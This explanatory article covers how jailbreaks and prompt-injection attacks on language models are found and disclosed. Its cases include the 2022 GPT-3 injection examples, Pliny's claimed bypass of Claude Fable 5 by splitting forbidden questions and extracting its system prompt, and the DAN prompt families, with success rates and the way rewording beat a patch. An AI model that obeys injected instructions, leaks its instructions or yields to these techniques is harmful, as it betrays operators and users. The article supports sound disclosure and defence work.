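# How attack techniques against large language models are discovered and shared

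## What an attack on a language model is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Providers, the companies that develop these models or offer them to users, train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer. Some providers also add safety classifiers, separate, smaller models that check inputs and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. An attack on a language model is an attempt to use text to get past these safeguards or take over what the model does. Attackers can type the text into the chat window or leave it where the model will read it, so they don't need a stolen password or access to a server.

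### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a bookshop's online assistant might have a rule against giving away the endings of novels. It refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is, but gives the name when the customer asks again as part of a story about a librarian. If the same wording also gets the assistant to swear, reveal the staff discount and discuss other customers, it is a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests.

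A "universal" jailbreak seldom unblocks everything. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the word in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* for a method that would unblock a wide range of *cyber* capabilities, a definition that doesn't cover biology or fraud. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of current models, counts universal jailbreaks separately for each domain and notes as an additional finding when one works in several. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also distinguishes two less serious kinds. Narrow harmful jailbreaks unblock one specific harmful behaviour, while minor ones only unblock requests that the company blocks as a precaution and thinks are probably harmless. Without more detail, an announcement that somebody has "jailbroken" a model could therefore refer to almost any level of severity.

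In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that a model processes, and the model follows them instead of its operator's or user's. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page of restaurant reviews, where a café owner has added an instruction for any AI system reading the page to recommend the café's pancakes. The assistant then recommends the pancakes in its summary. This is indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrived through a web page. It could also arrive through an email or a file.

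The two attacks differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and as *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a study of attacks on code-writing models, points out, it is often unclear who the victim is. The café owner's victim is the person who wanted an honest summary. Software security developed around cases like the café owner's, where a flaw exposes a product's users and a warning helps them protect themselves. A warning about a jailbreak reaches would-be attackers as well as ordinary users, and the people a jailbroken model might hurt may never have used it.

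### Flaws in behaviour and flaws in products

When the bookshop assistant gives away an ending, the model has given an answer that somebody's policy forbids, but the code has run as written, so there is no bug in the usual sense. A product flaw, by contrast, is in the software around the model, such as the mailbox it can read, the browser it can operate, or the system that keeps one customer's data separate from another's. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may obtain someone's files, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Engineers can often fix this kind of flaw by changing code.

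*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. "Vulnerability" is the security profession's word for conditions that may lead to an incident, and an "incident" is an event in which harm, loss or a violation has already occurred. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee also chose "flaw" over "vulnerability" in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, because they wanted a disclosure process that covered more than security. The choice of term can determine whether anyone reads a report. Longpre and colleagues write that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and directs content violations to separate channels.

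Prompt injection involves both the model and the product built on it. The underlying flaw is in the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next fragment of text. The damage depends on what the product allows the model to do. An assistant that can only summarise reviews will at worst produce a misleading summary, while one that can also read and send its user's email might forward private messages to a stranger.

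### The timetable that software security settled on

If people who find a flaw in ordinary software publish it at once, attackers learn of it before anyone has repaired it. If they tell only the vendor, the vendor may not act on the report for years. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the affected company first and publishes after an agreed or announced delay. Researchers and vendors fought over this practice for a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call it hard-won and want AI companies to adopt it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

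The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh handles much of this work and has coordinated reports since its founding in 1988. It acts as a go-between for finders who can't reach a vendor, or whose finding affects many vendors at once. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported the rule that gave the centre its leverage. From about 20 November of that year, it would make every report public within 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days as the default, but the centre may publish earlier or later if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the repair requires a change to an established standard.

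A case that goes through the centre runs roughly as follows, by CERT/CC's own description:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately. CERT/CC tries to verify it and decides whether to help; it turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.
2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, the period in which all parties keep the finding from the public so that the vendor can repair it. The 45 days run from the first attempt at contact, unless the parties negotiate another date.
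3. The vendor develops and tests a patch. Where possible, other companies that build on the flawed product receive it privately before the public hears anything.
4. CERT/CC assigns a CVE ID, a public identifier for one specific flaw in one specific product, unless the vendor has the authority to assign its own. Vendor and finder usually see the draft advisory a week or two before publication.
5. On the agreed day CERT/CC may publish its advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, and the vendor and the finder typically publish theirs. The CVE record enters a public list, and from there the US National Vulnerability Database.

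If the vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. The finder can go public at any time, so the embargo depends on their consent.

The other common deadline is 90 days, and its best-known user is Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. In the notice it sends with each report, Google Project Zero (2019) gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor does so, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which leaves users time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes them at the deadline. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team also publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of a report, without technical details. For instance, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker lists a flaw in Apple's macOS with a report date of 30 October 2026 and a deadline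 of 28 January 2027.

The practice is under some pressure in software security too. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents an argument that AI systems which discover software flaws have made a reactive, fragmented approach to disclosure untenable. The timetable still works tolerably well where its four assumptions hold, but all four are harder to meet with language models. It assumes that an advisory can warn people without giving them the means to attack, that a second person can reproduce the flaw, that some identifiable party can repair it, and that everyone can tell when the repair is complete.

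### Where language models strain it

Many jailbreaks are plain text, so anyone who can copy a published description can use one. Exploiting a flaw in a web browser generally requires working code, which an advisory can leave out while still identifying the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly because a would-be attacker can gather dangerous answers before the provider reacts. The difference from software is one of degree, since attackers sometimes build exploits from published advisories or from the patches themselves, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, and some jailbreaks take skilled prompting and many retries. The draft scores that effort separately from how easy the technique is to obtain, and a technique that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access.

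Results also vary from run to run. A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful requests that they count as successful. A screenshot of one success does not show whether a prompt works nearly always or hardly ever, because even an unreliable prompt is likely to succeed eventually if it is tried enough times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A prompt that works one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries.

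Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask finders to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a useful report also has to specify the model, its version, how the finder accessed it, and the finder's location, because people use a single model family through many products and settings. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text field.

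Someone who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell, because flaws in one general-purpose system often turn up in similar ones, a property that researchers call transfer. CERT/CC's advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that work across several services, and lists Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek among those vulnerable to one of them. A conscientious finder might have a dozen organisations to notify, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that the forms alone could take a day or more.

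In ordinary software, one faulty component can sit inside hundreds of products, but it generally has a maker who can issue a patch for all of them. CERT/CC had no such maker to contact when it published a note on a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method couldn't repair anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. CERT/CC concedes in *Why We Wrote This Guide* that a process built around one responsible vendor may suit some AI flaws badly. It has begun to adapt. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a new route by which AI flaw reports reach CERT/CC, whose staff can issue CVE IDs and notify the affected vendors.

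Attacks don't always transfer from one model to another. *AI Security Leaderboard* records numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, under both a random search and an expert-guided one. This is good evidence that providers' defences now differ a great deal, but it doesn't show that the two stronger models have no universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that extracted help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

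Finally, a fix for an attack on a language model usually lowers the attack's success rate but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The NCSC compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a technique that stops the database from reading user input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in that way. Jailbreaks seem similarly hard to eliminate. After a report about Claude Fable 5 led to the model's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. A different technique might succeed more often. Anthropic also acknowledges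 that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

If a safeguard blocked 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice the failed ones. Anthropic also says that what slips past its classifier may lack the detail an attacker needs. Still, repetition helps an attacker against a language model in a way that it doesn't against a properly patched browser.

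Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and they dispute Google's view that such fixes need long-term effort across disciplines, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two views are closer than they seem. A provider can often block a known technique quickly, which is a good reason to report it, but it can't promise that no rewording or new technique will get the same answer. The leaderboard's figures for two versions of Grok show this uneven progress. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four domains stayed about level or rose. This makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. A software embargo can end when the patch is out, but there is no agreement on how low a jailbreak's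 success rate must fall before it is safe to publish.

### Five channels

There is no settled procedure, so people who find flaws have improvised. According to Longpre in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they either email the developer discreetly and hear nothing more, or publicize the flaw on social media. Neither course ensures a repair. Techniques also become public through small online communities, such as forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing sites. Vendors and coordinators publish security advisories. Researchers post preprints, which are papers made public (usually on arXiv) before or without peer review, and some of this work later appears in peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings.

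The same technique can pass through several of these channels, and how seriously to take it depends partly on where it surfaced. It helps to compare the channels by whether hobbyists or professionals find techniques there, how fast the techniques spread, what evidence comes with a claim, and what, if anything, the provider knew beforehand. The evidence can range from a single screenshot to a success rate over hundreds of attempts on a named version of a model.

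## Social media: public claims within hours

A technique usually becomes public on social media when a user finds wording that works, by luck or after many tries, and posts a screenshot. Other users quickly copy the wording, vary it and post their own results, and journalists write about the posts that spread. Unless the user told the model's provider first, the provider's staff learn of the technique when everyone else does.

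Readers can sometimes confirm an attack posted on social media within minutes, as they could with the public examples of prompt injection in September 2022. At other times they have to decide whom to believe. In June 2026, for example, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic denied it.

### Prompt injection, 2022

In 2022, companies could pay to build products on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. A developer building a translation service would write an instruction to translate, add the customer's text to the end, and send both to the model as a single piece of text.

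Riley Goodside, a data scientist, demonstrated one possible consequence of this on Twitter on 11 September. (The Decoder's copy of his post is dated 12 September, presumably because of time zones.) He put a command in the text for translation to ignore the directions and produce a mocking phrase instead, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. It did so again after he added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks.

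By the following evening, Simon Willison, a British computer scientist, had proposed calling the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) also set out Goodside's examples as plain text and linked to a web page where anyone could run them, so readers didn't have to trust a screenshot. Willison's own variation got GPT-3 to print the developer's instruction along with its answer. This worried him because a start-up's carefully written instruction might be the most valuable thing it owned.

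Other people began testing defences almost at once, and Willison added their results to his post. On 12 September Goodside suggested putting the customer's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to defeat this. A few people proposed using a second AI prompt to detect attacks, but Marco Buono wrote an attack that included a message to the detector, which then reported that nothing was wrong. Niel Thiart pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already took the instruction and the customer's text in separate fields, but that version was vulnerable too.

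On 15 September a recruitment start-up released Remoteli.io, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users soon got it to take the blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. It also revealed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

The press followed quickly. Hackaday (2022) covered the problem on 16 September and traced it to Goodside's tweet. Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*, published the following week, credited Goodside with discovering the problem and Willison with naming it. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and received no immediate reply.

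### The private report that came first

Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, had already emailed OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022, the day its researcher Jon Cefalu found it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May.

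In one of its first tests, Preamble gave GPT-3 a list of sentences to mark as true or false. The team added a command to mark a sentence about a banana as false, and GPT-3 did so. Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the attack seemed so simple and effective that they decided to keep their exact methods private. The company wrote a white paper and applied for patents on ways to limit the damage. Its main idea was to separate trusted from untrusted tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) in the model's input, so that a customer's words couldn't act as commands.

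The finding would have become public on 17 June under CERT/CC's default of 45 days, or on 1 August under Google Project Zero's 90-day rule. Preamble's timeline lists no deadline, and no reply from OpenAI after the first. Preamble's researchers posted a version of the work themselves as a preprint on 5 September, six days before Goodside's posts. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) announced "a major security vulnerability in the public release of GPT-3". Gizmodo's later report mentions neither the preprint nor Preamble. Willison learned of the preprint from a user of the forum Hacker News.

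Preamble says it made the disclosure public on 22 September. In a comment at Schneier on Security (2022) dated the next day, Cefalu said he was making it public because the issue was in the news and people had used the attack in the wild.

OpenAI received the private report more than four months before Goodside's posts, but there is little public sign of what it did with the time. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* attributes this to the lack of a quick, easy fix for GPT-3. Secrecy may have kept the method from some pranksters over the summer, but that benefit was probably small because, as McHugh says, the models of 2022 had no access to company databases and couldn't control anyone's computer. Meanwhile, developers building on GPT-3 had no warning that a customer's text could override their instructions.

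Goodside's posts gave them that warning and showed everyone else the method. Remoteli.io's makers still released their bot four days later, so either they hadn't seen the warning or they didn't act on it.

Publicity didn't lead to a fix either. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote on 16 September that he didn't know how to stop the attack reliably. He hoped developers might one day send instructions and data to the model separately, which resembles Preamble's plan for trusted and untrusted tokens. By April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

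The public posts did bring in people neither company had hired. Within days they had tried several obvious defences and shown that each failed, which spared other developers from relying on them. Academic work took longer. *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a preprint of 17 November 2022, introduced a systematic way of composing such attacks and tested it on GPT-3. It covered goal hijacking, in which the model does the attacker's task, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals its instructions. Goodside and Willison had shown both by hand two months earlier.

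Preamble also lost most of the credit, at least at first. The Decoder named Goodside as the first person to notice the problem. Preamble published its emails partly to correct the record, and some later accounts adopted its version. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, wrote that Cefalu reported the problem privately in May and Goodside made it public in September. The main evidence for the May date is Preamble's own copy of its emails, while anyone can check the date of the 5 September preprint on arXiv.

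### Pliny and Claude Fable 5, 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that looked for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X less than 48 hours after the launch that they had "liberated" the model. Pliny described combining several methods, including lookalike characters, fictional and academic framings, and a modified version of Claude Opus 4.8. Pliny said the most effective method was to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts that passed the filters separately, then reassemble the result.

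SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots as evidence and released what they said was Fable 5's system prompt, the provider's hidden instructions for how the model should behave.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that none of this demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. After examining Pliny's examples, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained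 general information from public sources.

Outsiders could check only part of this.

| Claim | Evidence made public | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny: Fable 5 gave useful answers on restricted subjects | Several screenshots | Whether the visible text matched public sources, but not which model wrote it |
| Pliny: the released text was Fable 5's system prompt | The text itself | Whether other users could extract the same text |
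| Anthropic: some outputs came from elsewhere | A statement to the press | Very little without the company's records |
| Anthropic: the other outputs held only public information | A statement to the press | Whether a search turned up the same material |
| Anthropic: recent usage showed no dangerous bypass | A statement to the press | Nothing without access to users' conversations |

Anthropic had not confirmed that the system prompt was authentic when VPNCentral published *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Even an authentic prompt would prove only that Fable 5 had revealed its instructions. Anthropic runs its classifiers separately from the model, so extracting the instructions does not by itself bypass the classifiers.

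The two sides may disagree more about what counts as a jailbreak than about what happened. Anthropic accepted in its reply that Pliny got the model to continue after it had refused, which could well count as a jailbreak under the ordinary definition. But Anthropic reserved the word for something much more serious. The scale it later published includes minor jailbreaks, and Pliny's result might be one of these if the answers really were harmless.

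Anthropic's point about separate classifiers also only partly addresses Pliny's main method. As the company said, the classifiers keep running when someone overcomes a model's refusals, but they let through each part of a question that has been split into harmless parts. The important question is whether the reassembled answer would have helped an attacker more than an ordinary search would. Anthropic says it wouldn't have. Pliny's screenshots aren't enough to show whether that's true, and neither SecurityWeek nor Infobae mentions an independent expert's assessment.

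The safest conclusion is that Pliny got past some of the model's refusals, and that nobody has publicly shown that this produced dangerous help. Some coverage was less careful. Infobae's article attributed the claim to Pliny, but its headline stated as fact that somebody had hacked Fable 5 within two days. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) also treated the bypass as fact, and a reader commenting on 23 June took it to be Pliny's work. Amazon made a separate report about Fable 5 that month, which makes the coverage easier to misread.

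### What a screenshot leaves out

Even an unedited screenshot may not identify the model. A chat window usually shows a product name, and the provider can change the model behind it without changing the name. With Fable 5, the model could change from one answer to the next because flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. That might explain why Anthropic attributed some of Pliny's outputs to something other than Fable 5. Pliny also mentioned using a modified version of Opus 4.8, which is another possible explanation. Preamble, by contrast, recorded that its first report was about GPT-3's Davinci-002 model.

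Most screenshots also don't show the model's settings, such as the amount of randomness in its word choice, which developers can often adjust. They may omit an operator's hidden instructions or earlier messages, either of which can change how the model responds to the last message. Someone who copies the visible prompt into a new conversation may therefore get a refusal and wrongly conclude that the original post was fake.

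People seldom post their failures, so a screenshot of a successful attack doesn't show how often the prompt works. Other users' failed attempts to reproduce the result don't establish the success rate either, because the provider may have since blocked the technique or those users may have been unlucky.

It is harder still to judge whether the answer is correct. Goodside's examples didn't have this problem because anyone could see whether GPT-3 had translated the sentence or printed the mocking phrase. An answer about explosives or malicious software can look expert and still contain an error that makes it useless. Most people who see it on X don't know enough to tell, and testing it would be dangerous.

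A finder could fill most of these gaps by posting the whole conversation with the model's version, the settings and the number of attempts. Willison's post came close to this, and it did little harm because the worst output it showed was a silly phrase. An equally complete post about a jailbreak that extracts help with a weapon would give readers both the technique and the answer, so a responsible person can post less of the evidence when the claim is more serious.

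### Why some jailbreakers post anyway

Public posts get attention. Anthropic examined Pliny's examples, reviewed recent usage and gave journalists a detailed reply. If Pliny had reported the examples privately, the company could have reached the same conclusion without anyone else hearing of it. A public dispute lets other people question the company's definition of a jailbreak, but it also gives the company a reason to play down the finding.

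Infobae, citing a profile in *Time*, writes that Pliny began to share techniques openly after several companies ignored private warnings about flaws. Pliny also argues that people need to understand the risks before malicious users exploit them. This is Pliny's own account, reported second-hand, and it doesn't name the companies or the flaws, though it matches Longpre's account of unanswered emails to developers. But an ignored report doesn't justify publishing every detail, because the finder can announce that a weakness exists without sharing the working prompt.

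Recognition probably matters as well. The press credited Goodside within days, while Preamble had to publish old emails to claim a discovery it had made months earlier. Private reporting can also come with confidentiality terms that stop finders from discussing their work, which is a considerable drawback for people who depend on a public reputation, as anonymous jailbreakers do.

People who find attacks don't always stick to one approach. Preamble reported its attack privately, then published it once it was in the news. Pliny has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, according to Infobae, and has received funding from the investor Marc Andreessen. Pliny also runs a community of more than 20,000 members on Discord, a group chat service, where people develop new jailbreaks together.

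## Small communities: forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing sites

People who want to improve a jailbreak together usually do it somewhere quieter than X. They post in subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums, and talk in Discord servers, which are groups of chat rooms joined through an invitation link. They also upload prompts to prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT and copy other people's. On all three, someone typically posts a prompt, other members try it and reply with their results, and one of them posts a changed version.

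The fullest record of this activity is *Do Anything Now* (2023). Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing sites and two public datasets. The researchers mostly relied on the platforms' own labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak, so the collection probably includes prompts that never worked well. The study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and at a peer-reviewed security conference in 2024.

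### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The study takes its title from DAN, a family of prompts that users wrote for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Users originally asked the model to play a character with no rules, and repeated in several ways that this character could ignore OpenAI's policies. Shen and colleagues first found DAN on 8 January 2023, in a subreddit for sharing prompts. By 9 February, variants were appearing on other subreddits or Discord.

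Users kept the character and added to it. Some versions gave it points and took some away whenever it refused. Others had ChatGPT answer twice, once normally and once in character, so the user could see whether the trick had worked. A related family, which the researchers call "Advanced", also claimed that the user had special access and told the model to make up an answer if it didn't know one. That instruction may well get past a refusal, but it also makes the answer less trustworthy. "Advanced" prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the originals.

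Jailbreak prompts in general grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. It isn't clear that the extra text helped. Among the prompts the researchers later tested, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could easily be due to chance. Members of a group could see that a prompt had worked for somebody, but few would have known which part made it work.

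The researchers traced how prompts descended from one another by counting the single-character edits between each pair and grouping similar ones. They found 131 families of prompts, which the study calls "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared such a family over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The original DAN family lasted 276 days, until 11 October 2023, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's repeated patches ended it.

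### Who takes part

The 1,405 jailbreak prompts came from at least 803 user accounts, and 632 of these (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the users were amateurs. The users of 28 accounts kept refining prompts for over 100 days and shared an average of nine per account. The busiest user posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers in 250 days, and soon adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. There may be fewer people than accounts, since one person can have several. Someone who posted only once may still have tested other people's prompts for months.

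For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked people directly about their motives in 28 video interviews during December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included an artist, a game designer, several professors, employees of Microsoft and Google, and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

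Most of these testers worked in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described getting trapped for an hour or two in an experiment they hadn't meant to start. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly, and one wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Pay motivated professional researchers, and others hoped to be hired. Many mentioned the credit that came with a popular post.

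The interviewees treated techniques as common property. One compared the exchange of ideas in group chats to improvised theatre, in which people keep playing with the same idea, and several were careful not to take credit for other people's prompts. Professionals borrowed techniques too. A member of a corporate team said the team began its work on language models by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Professional testers from different employers also had an invitation-only group on Slack, a workplace chat service.

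Most interviewees had no organised way of recording what they tried. They kept scattered notes and screenshots, and many said they should do better. This helps explain why a community can refine a technique for months without measuring how often it works.

Inie and colleagues give few counts because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure how common each was. Their sample also leans towards people with good intentions, because they approached people who shared their work openly. They acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. Their description of the activity as non-malicious therefore applies to this open scene, at a time when one participant thought perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were active in it.

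These communities are far larger now, and their members' motives are more mixed. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek retelling of a feature in the *Guardian*, describes communities of thousands in which some members test for safety, some are curious or annoyed by the companies' filters, and some have much darker reasons. It profiles Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology, specialises in manipulating models emotionally, and reports what he finds to the companies. He found himself crying the day after one success, and said that spending hours manipulating something that answers back affects a person.

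### From Discord to the open web

Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks in 2023 generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing sites an average of 23 days later. They dated each prompt by its first appearance in their 14 sources, so some prompts may have been older. They chose their Discord servers from the 20 largest listed under "ChatGPT" in a public directory, which excluded private groups.

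Until August, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the newest large families appeared only on the website FlowGPT. Users there had started to package a prompt with a model as a ready-made service, which let others use the jailbreak without understanding it.

Some groups didn't want their prompts to spread. A family that the researchers call "Anarchy" appeared on Discord in April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, out of a recorded span of 159 days. Comments on Discord asked members not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected, so the delay was probably at least partly deliberate. OpenAI could have found most DAN prompts by reading Reddit, but it would have had to join the right Discord server to find this family before it spread.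 The study can't show how many groups kept their prompts more secret, since a prompt that never left a private server would not have been in the data.

### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and tested them on six models. They used GPT-4 to write 390 questions covering 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. They put every question to each model five times with each of the 55 prompts, for 107,250 attempts per model. They counted an attempt as successful if another language model, which agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, judged that the response answered the question.

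| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Average over the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The column without a jailbreak is needed to interpret the others because these models answered many of the questions without one, particularly those about politics, law and money. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions on political campaigning when asked plainly and only 89.6% with a jailbreak. In one case, a prompt for sexual role play made it decline to write campaign emails because they were out of character. Jailbreaks made a large difference on topics where the model rarely answered plain questions. Its answer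 rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2% on fraud and from 5.3% to 51.7% on illegal activity.

Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Another 129 prompts from smaller, less popular families had an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5, almost as high as that of the well-known families, and 16 of them exceeded 95%. A provider that blocked only the well-known families would have missed these prompts.

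The prompts became much less effective on 6 November 2023, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the 55 prompts fell to 10.3%, from 67.1% on the June version, and the best prompt's rate fell to 47.7%. The rate for plain questions barely changed, so the model hadn't become stricter in general. It also refused to add one and one when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves.

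Rewording the prompts undid part of the update's effect. The team tried adding misspellings, having a language model paraphrase the prompts, and translating them into Chinese and back. Depending on the method, the average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%, and the best prompt reached between 52% and 86%. The average was still well below the 68.5% measured in March, so the update was a real improvement. But on average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to beat a blocked prompt's previous success rate, which is little work for a Discord server with hundreds of members. Three prompts from the smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

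The rates describe models from 2023, some of them small research models, and are of little use for judging current systems with separate safety classifiers. The pattern of users rewording a prompt after it is blocked has lasted better than the rates.

The researchers notified OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT of their findings. They don't list Google, whose PaLM2 they had tested. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the notice, although they also write that FlowGPT's security team was investigating. It is unclear whether OpenAI's November update was related to the notice, since the prompts had been public for months.

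### A smaller sample from 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this kind of study into a monitoring system. Their software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025 for posts about attacks on language models. It extracted 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable and 198 remained after the team removed near-duplicates. Discord supplied 43% of these and Reddit 31%. The team then rewrote each one in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

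Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Emotional manipulation was the most successful kind of rewrite, at 4.9%. Attempts drawn from Discord succeeded slightly more often than those from Reddit or GitHub. The differences between platforms were statistically significant but small by the team's own measure.

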